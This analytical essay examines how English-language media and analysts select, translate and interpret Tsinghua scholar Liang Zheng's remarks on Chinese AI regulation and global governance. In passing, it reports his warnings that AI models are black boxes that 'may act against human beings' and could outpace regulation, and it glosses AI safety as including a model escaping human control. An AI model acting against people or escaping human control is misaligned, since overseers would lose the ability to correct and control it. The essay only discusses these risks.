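# How English-language observers read Liang Zheng on Chinese AI policy

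## Who Liang Zheng is and who reports him in English

Liang Zheng (梁正; Liang is the family name) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He is also a vice dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), a research and policy-advice institute, and director of its Center for AI Governance. Chinese ministries settle most of their AI rules out of public view, so foreign officials, companies and researchers look to scholars who take part in the debate, including Liang, for early hints of what is coming. Readers who don't read Chinese depend on others to select, translate and explain his remarks.

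### Career and posts

Liang trained as an economist. According to *Liang Zheng*, a Tsinghua University biography from his years as an associate professor, he entered the economics department of Nankai University in 1993 and received his doctorate there in 2003. That year he moved to Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management as a postdoctoral researcher, and he taught there from 2006. His subjects in those years were innovation policy, intellectual property, technical standards and the spread of corporate research across borders. He contributed to studies for the 12th and 13th Five-Year Plans and represented China at meetings of the OECD's science and technology policy committee.

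A later biography, I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng*, adds an executive leadership programme at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2010 and a year as a Fulbright visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2012. It also lists him as a member of expert groups for the National Innovation Survey (2014–2017) and the Sino-US Innovation Dialogue (2015–2018). He had left both before China issued its first binding rules on algorithms. The biography mentions no seat on a government AI committee. He may still hold one, but readers who see him called "an expert" in the news should not assume so. Some American academics first knew him as a specialist in innovation and trade. Georgetown University's *Liang Zheng* describes him as a member of a US-China faculty research group on business and trade.

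Neither Tsinghua biography dates his current appointments, but he cannot have become vice dean before April 2020, when the university approved the institute. I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Visits TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists three posts as of August 2023: professor, vice dean, and director of the Center for AI Governance. The following March, his school reposted a television interview as Tsinghua University's *CGTN专访丨梁正:中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024), which lists the same three posts in Chinese and adds a fourth, deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, also at Tsinghua. He was still vice dean in April 2026, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). The Chinese name of the centre he directs translates literally as "AI governance research center", and some English texts call it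 that. English-language outlets sometimes get his titles wrong.

Liang Zheng can be confused with another Beijing academic who publishes in English under the same name. The other Liang Zheng is an associate professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, with a doctorate in economics from Clark University in Massachusetts and papers on housing segregation and city amenities. Zheng is presumably the surname in this case, since the co-authors' names on those papers are in Western order. A search for "Liang Zheng" and "economist" brings up both people.

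### The institute

I-AIIG is a university-level body, which at Tsinghua puts it above any single school or department. Its stated purpose is partly academic, to raise Tsinghua's standing in the study of AI governance, and partly political, to give "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in the field. In March 2024, Liang described it to visitors from Globethics, an ethics organisation, as an institute for AI governance research and "policy consultation", according to the summary in I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Meets with Globethics President* (2024).

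Liang is one of two vice deans of I-AIIG, and Xue Lan is its dean. Xue is better known and holds more official positions. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* lists him as chair of China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance and a member of a United Nations committee on public administration. He was also dean of Liang's school until 2018. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks announced a joint counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Xue introduced it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The two men work in the same building on the same subject, but their shared affiliation does not justify reading Xue's views into Liang's remarks.

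Much of the institute's visible work is international exchange. It runs an annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum and lists Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Technical University of Munich and several UN bodies among its partners. Christoph Lütge, who directs the Munich university's AI ethics institute, has sat on I-AIIG's academic committee since 2021, and Liang's visit to him in the summer of 2023 was I-AIIG's first to a foreign partner after the pandemic. In July 2026 I-AIIG co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and in August it received diplomats from the South Korean embassy. I-AIIG's *UNU HUB* names Liang as one of two coordinators of a joint centre with the United Nations University, which is to study the ethical risks of AI and train policymakers from poorer countries. A good share of his English-language statements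 therefore come from occasions where he is speaking to foreigners about cooperation, which affects what he talks about.

### The rules he is asked about

China has regulated AI piece by piece. Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, identifies three measures as the most concrete of the early ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the drafting of all three.

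On 31 December 2021, the CAC and three other bodies issued the rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a news or video app shows next. Sheehan traces them to the Communist Party's alarm in 2017 over ByteDance news apps that used an algorithm to choose what people read. The final text also protected delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, barred excessive price discrimination and let users switch off personalised recommendations. It created the algorithm registry, a government database where developers must file information on how they train and use their algorithms. Developers must also assess their own systems for 安全 (*anquan*), which can mean either "safety" or "security".

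The CAC then finalised rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, and they took effect in January 2023. They cover text, images, sound and video that an algorithm has generated or altered, and require a conspicuous label wherever the material might mislead the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the rules were finalised. The regulator decided that rules written for deepfakes were inadequate for chatbots, and in April 2023 it published a draft on generative AI. The draft required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that Sheehan thought developers might never be able to meet. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, the CAC released interim measures on 13 July 2023 that dropped this requirement and exempted research not open to the public. The measures took effect that August.

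China still has no single AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, and the national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026. No official draft had appeared as of August 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. The law is therefore a useful test of forecasts about Chinese policy. Meanwhile, regulators have kept adding narrow measures: labels for AI-generated content from September 2025, ethics reviews from March 2026 and rules for AI companions from July 2026. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against companies that had not filed their systems or labelled their content.

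### Who carries his words into English

Most direct quotations of Liang come from English-language Chinese state media. CGTN, the international arm of the state broadcaster, interviewed him on video for about six and a half minutes in March 2024. Guo (2024) wrote the interview up as the first article in a series on AI, mixing quotations and paraphrase with Guo's own paragraphs on Chinese, European and American rules. Guo does not say whether Liang spoke in English or Chinese, so readers cannot tell whether the quotations are Liang's own words or a translator's.

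State outlets often attach his comments to a government announcement. China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025) prints excerpts from an interview under an editor's note about an initiative that Premier Li Qiang had unveiled in New York that week. It carries a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's. The following month, CGTN's *Expert* (2025) featured him in a programme on the Global Governance Initiative, another official scheme, and put praise for it in the headline. The Global Times (2025), a party-run tabloid, asked him about a Chinese action plan on AI. Each outlet chose the topic, a Chinese policy to be explained to foreigners. He may well believe everything he said, but these interviews give him little opening to say where he would have done things differently, so readers cannot infer his opinions from the lack of criticism.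 Liang's (2025) *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, an article under his byline, is somewhat closer to his own voice, though it too appeared in China Daily.

I-AIIG's English news pages are the next largest source. They are good evidence of where he was, whom he met and what post he held, but weaker evidence of what he said. The institute's account of his April 2026 keynote, at an online conference with a Barcelona research institute, quotes one full sentence and paraphrases the rest. The reports also appear late. That one went up ten days after the event, the one on the Globethics meeting after a month, and the one on the Munich visit after about six weeks. His colleagues write these reports and have no reason to include a hostile question or an awkward answer.

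One statement by Liang can also look like several when other sites repeat it. In April 2026 a group of Chinese scientific societies published an initiative on global AI governance, with comments from Liang. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) carried an English account. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*, on a policy-tracking site outside China, summarised his comments from a release, and CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* gave a shorter version of much the same summary. I-AIIG then listed the item on its home page in Digital Watch's words, without the job titles. All four mentions go back to one occasion, and none of the later versions adds a question put directly to Liang.

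Specialist newsletters offer more interpretation. Concordia AI started one, *AI Safety in China*, in 2023 and was still publishing it in September 2026. A typical item gives the background to a speech or document, summarises it with short translated quotations and links to the original, and closes with a paragraph on its implications. In the first issue, the editors covered a Chinese ambassador's speech at the UN Security Council this way and concluded that it suggested official concern about extreme risks. The format usefully separates what the speaker said from the editors' interpretation. The newsletter concentrates on extreme risks from the most advanced models, so its editors are more likely to be interested in Liang's comments on loss of control than in his comments on standards for self-driving cars.

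Translators alter the argument less and the vocabulary more. A full translation keeps the qualifications that a news quotation drops, but the translator still has to decide whether to write "safety" or "security" each time 安全 appears. DigiChina, a Stanford University project edited by Graham Webster, describes itself as a "collaborative effort to analyze and understand Chinese technology policy developments" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*). It focuses mostly on laws, official documents and the agencies behind them (DigiChina, 2025). Interviews with individual professors are a lower priority, and it does not appear to have translated or quoted Liang.

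Policy analysts work less closely with anyone's exact words. Sheehan, who writes for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, calls his method reverse engineering. He starts with a finished regulation, breaks it into terms and requirements, and traces each one back to the officials, scholars and journalists who shaped it. In this kind of work, a scholar's statement matters as a possible source for a clause in a rule. Readers learn which people the analyst considers important, and Sheehan names Liang as one of them, but they may never see a sentence the scholar wrote.

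Neither Reuters, the London-based news agency, nor Hong Kong's South China Morning Post appears to have quoted Liang in English. News agencies and newspapers like these usually give an outside expert a sentence or two within a story about something else. Analysts then use their reports. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, cites a Reuters dispatch for China's 2025 proposal of a global AI cooperation organisation. The foreign press does cover Liang's subject. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, is about the growing burden of AI rules on Chinese companies.

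Only some of these sources are Western, although people often call the whole group "Western analysts". Carnegie and DigiChina are American. Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that describes itself as independent and free of government funding, and its staff work under the same political conditions as the scholars they report on. The South China Morning Post is a Hong Kong paper. CGTN, China Daily and I-AIIG are in Beijing, and they supply nearly all the sentences that English readers can attribute to Liang himself.

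## Where analysts place him in the making of Chinese AI rules

The clearest outside statement about Liang's part in Chinese rule-making comes from Sheehan, who in one sentence in 2023 listed him among the notable scholars in the country's AI governance debate. How much this shows about his influence depends on what counts as influence.

A scholar has influenced a regulation if some requirement, definition or term in it would be different without that scholar's work. This is hard to observe, so people tend to infer influence from prominence, access or formal office. Liang is prominent. Tsinghua University says he helped lead lectures and discussions on AI ethics for more than 300 people on 5 August 2026, but no regulator has to act on what he says at such an event. Officials may give a scholar access, through a meeting or a commissioned report, and still change nothing. Formal office gives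 a person a defined role, as when Xue Lan chaired the expert committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, but a committee's text does not show which member wrote which line.

### The policy funnel

Sheehan's "policy funnel" model of how China makes AI rules has four layers: real-world events, Xi Jinping and party ideology, the "world of ideas", and the party and state bureaucracy. Sheehan warns that proposals often "pinball" between the layers rather than moving steadily from top to bottom, and that the order and weight of the layers change with the issue.

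Real-world events create the need for a rule and limit what regulators can do. ChatGPT prompted the 2023 rules on generative AI. Scholars can document such events, as labour sociologists did with delivery riders' working conditions, but Sheehan does not connect Liang with any of them.

Xi and party ideology determine what counts as a problem. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules in detail. State media did not describe him as directing them, and the rules lacked the uncompromising quality of policies he has taken over personally. He did set a direction, saying in 2018 that AI must be "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable". Xi and party ideology constrain most scholars, since nobody will entertain a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes. A few scholars have addressed the leadership in person. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) write in *The State of AI Safety in China*,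 a report for Concordia AI, that the computer scientist Gao Wen gave a presentation on AI to Xi and other leaders in 2018. They mention no such presentation by Liang.

Sheehan places Liang in the world of ideas, where scholars, think tanks, AI scientists, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over problems and remedies. He describes the AI debate as unusually open for China, because the questions are technical and new and ministries have not spent decades defending positions on them. Debate narrows as a subject becomes more politically sensitive. Officials can draw on these debates, but the debates do not settle policy.

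Officials at the CAC and the ministries that co-sign its rules settle the final text. Liang belongs to none of these bodies. But regulators sometimes ask outside scholars to draft text, so his place in the world of ideas does not rule out his helping to write the rules.

### What the 2023 paper says about him

The sentence names Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Liang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Shortly before it, Sheehan credits I-AIIG only with producing "sophisticated reports" that drew lessons from the regulation of algorithms abroad and made recommendations for China. He makes a stronger claim for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, calling it "particularly influential" and adding that its experts have worked closely with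 the CAC.

Sheehan does not say what Liang argued or which officials read it, and he does not trace any provision to Liang. But Sheehan reads the Chinese documents and talks to people involved in making the policy, and Liang is one of four people he chose to name from a large field. The mention is an informed opinion of Liang's standing among scholars.

Sheehan does not identify the I-AIIG reports he had in mind. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, cites two likely candidates in its notes. Liang wrote both with Zeng Xiong and Zhang Hui. One, which I-AIIG dates to April 2022, examines the European Union's AI Act and its implications for China. The other, from June 2022, reviews the regulation of algorithms in Europe and the United States and discusses how to build a comprehensive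 Chinese framework. The second paper closely fits Sheehan's description, though neither he nor Elmgren and Guest make the connection.

If these are the right papers, their dates limit which rules they could have influenced. The rules on recommendation algorithms were in force by March 2022, before either paper appeared. The authors may have shown officials earlier versions, but nobody has reported that they did. The papers came out while the CAC was revising its January 2022 draft rules on deep synthesis. Only the 2023 generative AI rules were drafted and issued after both papers appeared. Testing for influence would require comparing the papers' recommendations with successive drafts to see whether any wording or requirements appeared in the papers first.

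Elmgren and Guest recommend I-AIIG to foreign governments as a partner for international cooperation. Their discussion of the institute covers Xue, honorary president Fu Ying and another vice dean, Xiao Qian, but Liang appears only in the notes, as a co-author.

### What the 2024 paper traces, and to whom

According to the 2023 paper, later papers in the series would explore what "these and other scholars" had contributed. The next, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), covers the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Of the four scholars, only Sun Ping appears in it.

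Sun's case shows what good evidence of influence looks like. Sun and other sociologists spent years surveying food-delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long exposé, which caused a public outcry. The following July the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and the CAC then wrote protections for such workers into its rules. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted these protections. Sheehan can therefore identify the original research, trace its route into the rules and cite confirmation from people involved, although the advisers credited the magazine article and not Sun's academic work.

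Sheehan's other cases are less certain. In a May 2020 report, Tencent's research institute promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative to "deepfake". Chinese state media had never used the term before then, and in January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. Sheehan could not establish how it got there. The algorithm registry has two possible origins. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after the death of a student who had found a bogus medical treatment through a Baidu advertisement. Years later, during the CAC's consultations, an expert whom Sheehan does not name pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Liang's institute specialises in such foreign comparisons, but that is not enough to conclude that the expert was Liang.

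Sheehan announced a third paper, on the debates behind the generative AI rules. Those debates are the most promising place to look for Liang's influence, given the dates of his publications.

### How the regulator consults experts

The CAC has long experience of controlling online content but less expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so it relies heavily on outsiders. Sheehan reports that the agency may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some join an informal conversation or a workshop, others write a commissioned report, and a few draft parts of the regulation, sometimes as members of a formal "expert drafting small group". The CAC does not always publish who belongs to these groups.

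Which experts the CAC consults depends partly on which of its dozen or more bureaus is in charge, because a bureau chief may turn to people they already know. The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, while the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau appears to have drafted the first version of the generative AI rules. An expert who worked closely with one bureau may have had no part in the other's work.

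Other CAC bureaus then comment on the text, followed by other ministries. The CAC publishes a draft for public comment, revises it and sends it round the ministries again. Officials can change the experts' work at each stage. The final rules on recommendation algorithms, for instance, include a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices that was not in the draft. Sheehan thinks the market regulator, which co-signed only the final version, probably asked for the ban.

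Liang's absence from accounts of the drafting is weak evidence that he took no part, because he could have advised the CAC without either side announcing it. Some scholars do publicise such work, and Liang's institute biography lists no role in drafting AI rules. But even proof that he took part would not show that he changed anything, since he might have been one of a hundred people the regulator asked.

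### Carnegie's 2025 study

A later Carnegie paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), does not name Liang. It uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to reconstruct the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Xue introduced at the Paris summit. It profiles four people who helped build the association: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi.

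All four have strong international reputations or official connections. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Zeng sits on a national AI governance committee and has briefed the UN Security Council. Xue advises the State Council from outside government and was the lead drafter of a paper on AI safety as a global public good, which several Chinese institutions published. Xue is the only person on both this list and Sheehan's.

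The two lists differ largely because the papers cover different subjects. Sheehan studied domestic rules on online algorithms, while Singer and his co-authors studied how a small group concerned about catastrophic risks won support for the association, whose main job is to represent China abroad. The association does not appear to test AI models or to have its own staff or budget. Someone who mattered a great deal to the rules on recommendation algorithms could easily have had no part in the association. The study by Singer and his co-authors does suggest that Liang was not one of its leading founders, although I-AIIG co-hosted the launch.

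The study also describes the advantages of working at Tsinghua, where the association has its listed address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to senior officials. Liang may benefit from these connections, but the authors do not say that he does. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The authors take this as a sign that the group behind the association may be affecting the leadership's thinking. They expected the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July to give an early indication of the association's influence in China. The association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. This gave its members a larger platform, but it does not prove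 that they affected the rules.

### Concordia AI's 2024 report

Liang is also missing from Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, in which Zhou and colleagues name Xue, as dean of I-AIIG, among the signatories of a statement by Chinese and Western experts on "red lines" that AI must not cross. Their chapter on expert opinion covers the risks of loss of control and biological weapons from the most advanced models, and how much developers should spend on safety. Liang's papers on European and American regulation fall outside those subjects, so his absence from the chapter is not surprising.

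His absence from their chapter on domestic governance is a little more significant, because that chapter covers the preparations for a national AI law. They describe two unofficial drafts. Experts at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one, publishing a first version in August 2023 and a second in April 2024. Zhang Linghan, another scholar on Sheehan's list, led the other, which came out in March 2024. Representatives of the CAC, the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the legislature's legal affairs commission attended a meeting where Zhang's draft was discussed. The report records no similar access for Liang. However, it mainly covers the seven months before May 2024, and Concordia AI published a new edition in July 2026.

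## What he is quoted as saying and how it is put into English

Most of Liang's statements available in English date from March 2024 or later. In them he favours regulating AI, says China uses it mainly to improve existing industries, and objects to Western governments excluding other countries from AI development and rule-making. These views usually reach English readers through a reporter, an editor or a colleague, who may change Liang's emphasis, his vocabulary or even his name.

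### Regulation and loss of control

Liang argued for regulation in the CGTN interview of March 2024. Guo (2024), in *Tech Talk*, summarises him as saying that regulating the use of AI will not slow its development and will help the industry grow better. Companies had complained that they were already developing slowly and that new norms would hold them back further. Liang replied that the industry would face greater risk without a "red line", and that regulations and standards "are not restricting the development but helping the industry develop better". He gives no example of a rule that has helped a company, so the interview offers little evidence for his view.

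In the same interview he talked about losing control of AI, calling the inner workings of large models a "black box" and saying that AI "may act against human beings". He called this an "uncontrollable risk" because scientists cannot yet explain the abilities that emerge in such models. He said that telling a different kind of intelligence what is good for humans is like telling a monkey what it should do, and that since people can't communicate with it, they can only "put it in the zoo" or impose restrictions. In China Daily on 6 February 2025, he again warned about AI, saying it could outpace regulation, "leading to catastrophic consequences".

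He wants governments to handle such dangers together. He told CGTN that the Cold War powers had managed to agree on some nuclear arms control, so "why can't we do the same with possible threats of AI?" He blamed the United States and "some Western countries" for shutting others out of AI development "in the name of so-called security and value", and said this could fragment international governance. He also compared AI to climate change as a problem that nobody can solve without China.

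### China's international proposals

Liang's China Daily article expands on this complaint. He argues that Western governments have formed "exclusive circles" for ideological reasons, that many poorer countries lack the infrastructure and skilled people to cope with AI, and that states are competing over standards. He presents China's approach, including its support for a UN-based system, as the remedy.

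He took a sharper tone that August in a column for Xinhua, the state news agency. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, Liang (2025) praised the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China had released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. He contrasted it with the White House's AI action plan, released three days earlier, which called for stronger export controls and for countering the influence of specific countries in international bodies. "The geopolitical undertones are unmistakable," he wrote. As evidence of the Chinese plan's cooperative spirit, he noted that it uses "global" 20 times, "international" 16 times, and terms such as "sharing" and "joint building" 29 times. He doesn't say whether he counted the words in the Chinese or the English text, and the totals could differ. The counts show how the drafters wanted to present the plan, but they are weak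 evidence of what any government will do. Liang himself described the existing international consensus on AI governance as "fragile, weakly binding, and uneven in implementation".

In September 2025 he gave China Daily an interview about the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, a Chinese proposal to help other countries, especially poorer ones, adopt AI. He called it "more than a policy proposal" and described it as a public good. His main argument was that past industrial revolutions succeeded because people widely adopted new technologies as well as inventing them. He also pointed out that developers train many AI systems on English-language data, which leaves other languages and cultures poorly represented. The most advanced generative models, he said, "should remain a shared resource". Many leading developers do not share their best models, so "remain" is an odd word choice.

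The following month CGTN included him in a television programme about the Global Governance Initiative, Xi Jinping's proposal for reforming international institutions. Liang said the initiative offered "helpful ideas and guidelines" and could help build a system "not about winners or losers, but about tackling shared challenges together". CGTN's headline called it "key to building inclusive AI governance", a stronger claim than any it quotes from Liang.

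### How China uses and governs AI

Liang has also explained China's domestic approach to IEEE Spectrum, an American engineering magazine, which published *The U.S. and China are pursuing different AI futures* on 19 February 2026. The article contrasts American investors and policymakers, who treat AI as a race, with a Chinese government more interested in immediate economic benefits. "In China we define AI as an enabler to improve existing industry," Liang says in the passage that Tsinghua University reposted, naming healthcare, energy and agriculture as examples. The quotation supports the article's description of China and is a rare case of a publication outside China quoting him directly.

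Two weeks later, on 5 March, an English version of a Chinese newswire item reported a more specific recommendation. According to GMT8 Press' *Two-way connectivity of supply and demand* (2026), he said the next step was to make AI cheaper to use and easier for the market to accept, through "open application scenarios, innovative policies, and moderate subsidies". This goes further than his general support for adoption because subsidies would cost the government money. The item is a single sentence and does not specify who should receive the subsidies or how large they should be.

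He gave a broader account in his keynote on 17 April 2026 at the online conference with the Barcelona institute. I-AIIG quotes only one sentence from the speech: "AI governance requires a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention". He reportedly added that open-source development, in which developers release their software for others to use and modify, can spread innovation but requires stronger governance. He also saw opportunities for China and Europe to cooperate on self-driving cars and healthcare, and called for more dialogue on standards.

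At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Liang introduced a series of studies by the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) on how Chinese organisations use AI in education, finance, government services and transport. The institute's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) also names him as moderator of a discussion on China's contribution to AI governance. It records that "the participants" stressed balancing innovation with safety but attributes no opinion to Liang.

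### Quotation, paraphrase and summary

Reporters present direct quotations as Liang's own words, though someone may have translated or tidied them. Guo edits one of his sentences slightly by adding "Actually" in brackets. Another quotation is hard to interpret because Liang says that the AI Safety Summit in the UK "must involve China", which had already attended it four months earlier. He may have meant that the organisers had been right to invite China, or that future summits should do the same. If he was speaking Chinese, the translator would have had to choose a tense, because Chinese verbs do not mark one.

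Tsinghua's public policy school reposted the interview under a different headline. CGTN's original headline was a question about how regulation affects AI's development. The title of the repost, CGTN's *中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024), translates as "China's exploration and practice in the field of AI regulation", which shifts attention from Liang's argument about industry to China's record. The school's introduction says a text version (文字稿) of the interview follows, but the text is CGTN's English article, including Guo's own closing paragraphs, which a careless reader could mistake for Liang's words.

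In China Daily's September 2025 interview, it is even harder to tell Liang's words from an editor's. The newspaper calls the text "excerpts" but prints no questions, and the answers run together as a short essay in which Liang never says "I". Readers can't tell what the interviewer asked or where the editor made cuts. Phrases such as "mutual respect and win-win principles" are standard in Chinese diplomacy and could have come from either Liang or an editor. The two signed articles are better evidence because Liang put his name to the whole argument.

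A paraphrase can make a common phrase look like a personal view. According to I-AIIG's summary of the April 2026 keynote, Liang said that China has moved toward a "more institutionalized, scenario-based, and systematic model". About six weeks later, China Daily (2026) published interview excerpts in which Zeng Tieyong, who directs a mathematical AI centre at Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University, described a "more institutionalized, scenario-specific and operational stage". Zeng was discussing a different subject, a pilot programme for reviewing AI ethics. The similarity suggests that this is a common way to describe Chinese policy, which makes the phrase weak evidence of Liang's own analysis. I-AIIG's page links to a recording of the conference, so readers can check what Liang said.

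Independent translators usually make such checks easier. When Pekingnology translated a 2026 speech by Xue Lan, it said where the Chinese text had appeared and that Xue had revised the English. No comparable translation of Liang appears to exist from DigiChina or ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, though a text that reversed his name to "Zheng Liang" would be easy to miss. Without an outside translation, readers have no independent check on the versions from Tsinghua and the state media.

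### Errors in his name and titles

GMT8 Press gives his name correctly in its headline, but the sentence below attributes the statement to "Li Zheng". Li and Liang are different surnames, so anyone who copies the sentence without the headline will credit the wrong person. The item also drops "International" from the name of his institute and calls his school the "School of Public Administration". That is a reasonable literal translation of 公共管理学院, but Tsinghua's English name for the school is the School of Public Policy and Management.

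Digital Watch names Liang correctly but misstates two of his positions. Its summary of the April 2026 initiative by Chinese scientific societies calls him director of I-AIIG, a post held by Xue. The error probably arose because Liang directs the Center for AI Governance. The summary also calls him "deputy secretary-general" of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, where Tsinghua lists him as deputy director. Someone may have confused the institute with the similarly named China Science and Technology Policy Research Association, which organised the initiative.

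The same item introduces another Tsinghua professor as Cui Yong and then calls him "Yong", as though Yong were his surname. The version on Tsinghua University's page omits Liang's titles but keeps a stray comma after his name in "Liang Zheng, said governance is not keeping pace with technological development". Digital Watch's site still has the original error, and analysts may copy it from there.

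### Safety, security and 安全

The word 安全 (*anquan*) appears in the Chinese terms for both food safety (食品安全) and national security (国家安全). In English writing about AI, "safety" usually refers to harm from the system itself, such as a model that gives dangerous advice or escapes human control. "Security" more often suggests hackers, hostile states or threats to a government. The translator's choice of word can therefore make the same Chinese sentence sound like a remark about engineering or about national defence.

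Liang's China Daily article offers the best available comparison of English and Chinese wording. A Tsinghua website reposted it on 13 February 2025 with a Chinese summary, which uses 安全 where Liang's English uses several different words.

| Chinese summary, with 安全 left untranslated | English article |
|---|---|
| 全球AI安全峰会 (global AI *anquan* summits) | "global summit on AI safety" |
| AI安全研究机构 (AI *anquan* research bodies) | "AI safety research institutes" |
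| 更统一、安全的全球体系 (a more unified, *anquan* global system) | "a more integrated, secure global system" |
| 发展与安全的平衡 (a balance between development and *anquan*) | "balancing development with security" |
| 不发展就是最大的不安全 (not developing is the greatest lack of *anquan*) | "the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity" |
| 提高安全性 (to improve *anquan*) | "improve safety" |

The comparison has limits. The Chinese text is a summary, and according to the website, the article first appeared in China Daily, so Liang may have written it in English, or someone may have translated an unpublished Chinese draft. Still, the two versions show how the same ideas are expressed in each language.

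Word choice matters most in the sentences about development. Liang probably meant "security" broadly when he wrote of "balancing development with security", since his next sentence is about addressing AI's risks while meeting countries' need for development. An English reader may instead think of export controls or espionage. I-AIIG's summary of his April 2026 keynote describes a model that "balances innovation and safety". Both phrases could come from the same Chinese formula, but someone comparing only the English texts might conclude that his concern had moved from national security to the behaviour of AI systems. In both the Chinese and English versions of the article, Liang attributes to China the view that a lack of development is the greatest insecurity, and he does not say that he agrees.

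Some writers use both "safety" and "security" in English. For example, at I-AIIG's July 2026 forum, an industry association and a vehicle-testing company launched an "Automobile AI Safety and Security" testing programme. In a car, software that fails to detect a pedestrian is a safety problem, while a hacker taking over the steering is a security problem. Using both words keeps both meanings, but it can suggest that the speaker distinguished between them when the Chinese has only one word.

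Other terms in the article also change between the languages. The Chinese summary says that China is exploring 敏捷治理, usually translated as "agile governance", which means that regulators revise rules quickly as technology changes. The English article calls this "a flexible governance model". "Flexible" can suggest lenient rules, and a reader searching for Liang's views on agile governance would not find this article. The Chinese is blunter about international competition. It describes countries competing for 主导权, the leading or dominant role, in setting standards and international rules, while the English describes them competing "to influence" standards and governance.

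The English article is stronger on the dangers of AI because it includes the warning about "catastrophic consequences", which the Chinese summary leaves out. The summary does keep the point that AI should benefit humanity and not slip out of control. The warning may have been left out only to save space, but someone who read only the Chinese would think Liang less worried than the English article suggests.

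## Whether his statements show what officials think

Foreign readers who look to Liang for hints of Chinese policy are moving from "Liang says X" to "officials think X". The inference needs four premises:

1. The published account of what he said is accurate.
2. He has access to officials who work on AI policy.
3. The statement reflects that access, and not his own opinion or his loyalty to a policy already announced.
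4. The officials who decide share the view.

Doubt about any one premise weakens the whole inference. If a reader gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Officials might still agree with Liang if a premise is false, but the reader would need other evidence to know that.

### Accuracy and access

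The first premise is the easiest to defend. The known errors in reports about Liang, such as the wrong surname in the GMT8 Press item, concern names and titles, and nobody appears to have shown that an outlet invented or reversed one of his opinions. His school reposted CGTN's text of the March 2024 interview, which it probably would not have done if he had objected to it. Readers can rely on the signed articles and the CGTN interview for his public position, but an aggregator's account of it needs a second source.

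The evidence that Liang has access to officials is circumstantial. He has done research for government plans, and the CAC consults so many people about its AI rules that it may well have asked him. He also works under Xue Lan, whom AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as "a key adviser to China's powerful State Council". But Xue's access does not show that Liang has any, and Liang's known government work concerned innovation, not AI regulation. The CAC keeps its advisers secret, so Liang could be one of them, but the secrecy is not evidence that he is.

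A scholar may also learn less from access to officials than outsiders imagine. An official who commissions a report on European law shows an interest in the subject but does not reveal what the ministry intends to do about it.

### Inside knowledge, opinion or loyalty

The third premise is much harder to establish, because a scholar may say the same thing whether passing on something learned from officials, giving a personal view or repeating the party line.

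Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay about three computer scientists, acknowledges that prominent people sometimes promote a message whether or not they agree with it. But it argues that where the leadership has not settled on a position, intellectuals have "considerable leeway" to comment on their own subjects, and what they choose to say is some indication of what they think. This is a reason to believe that Liang is sincere, but it does little to show that officials share his opinions.

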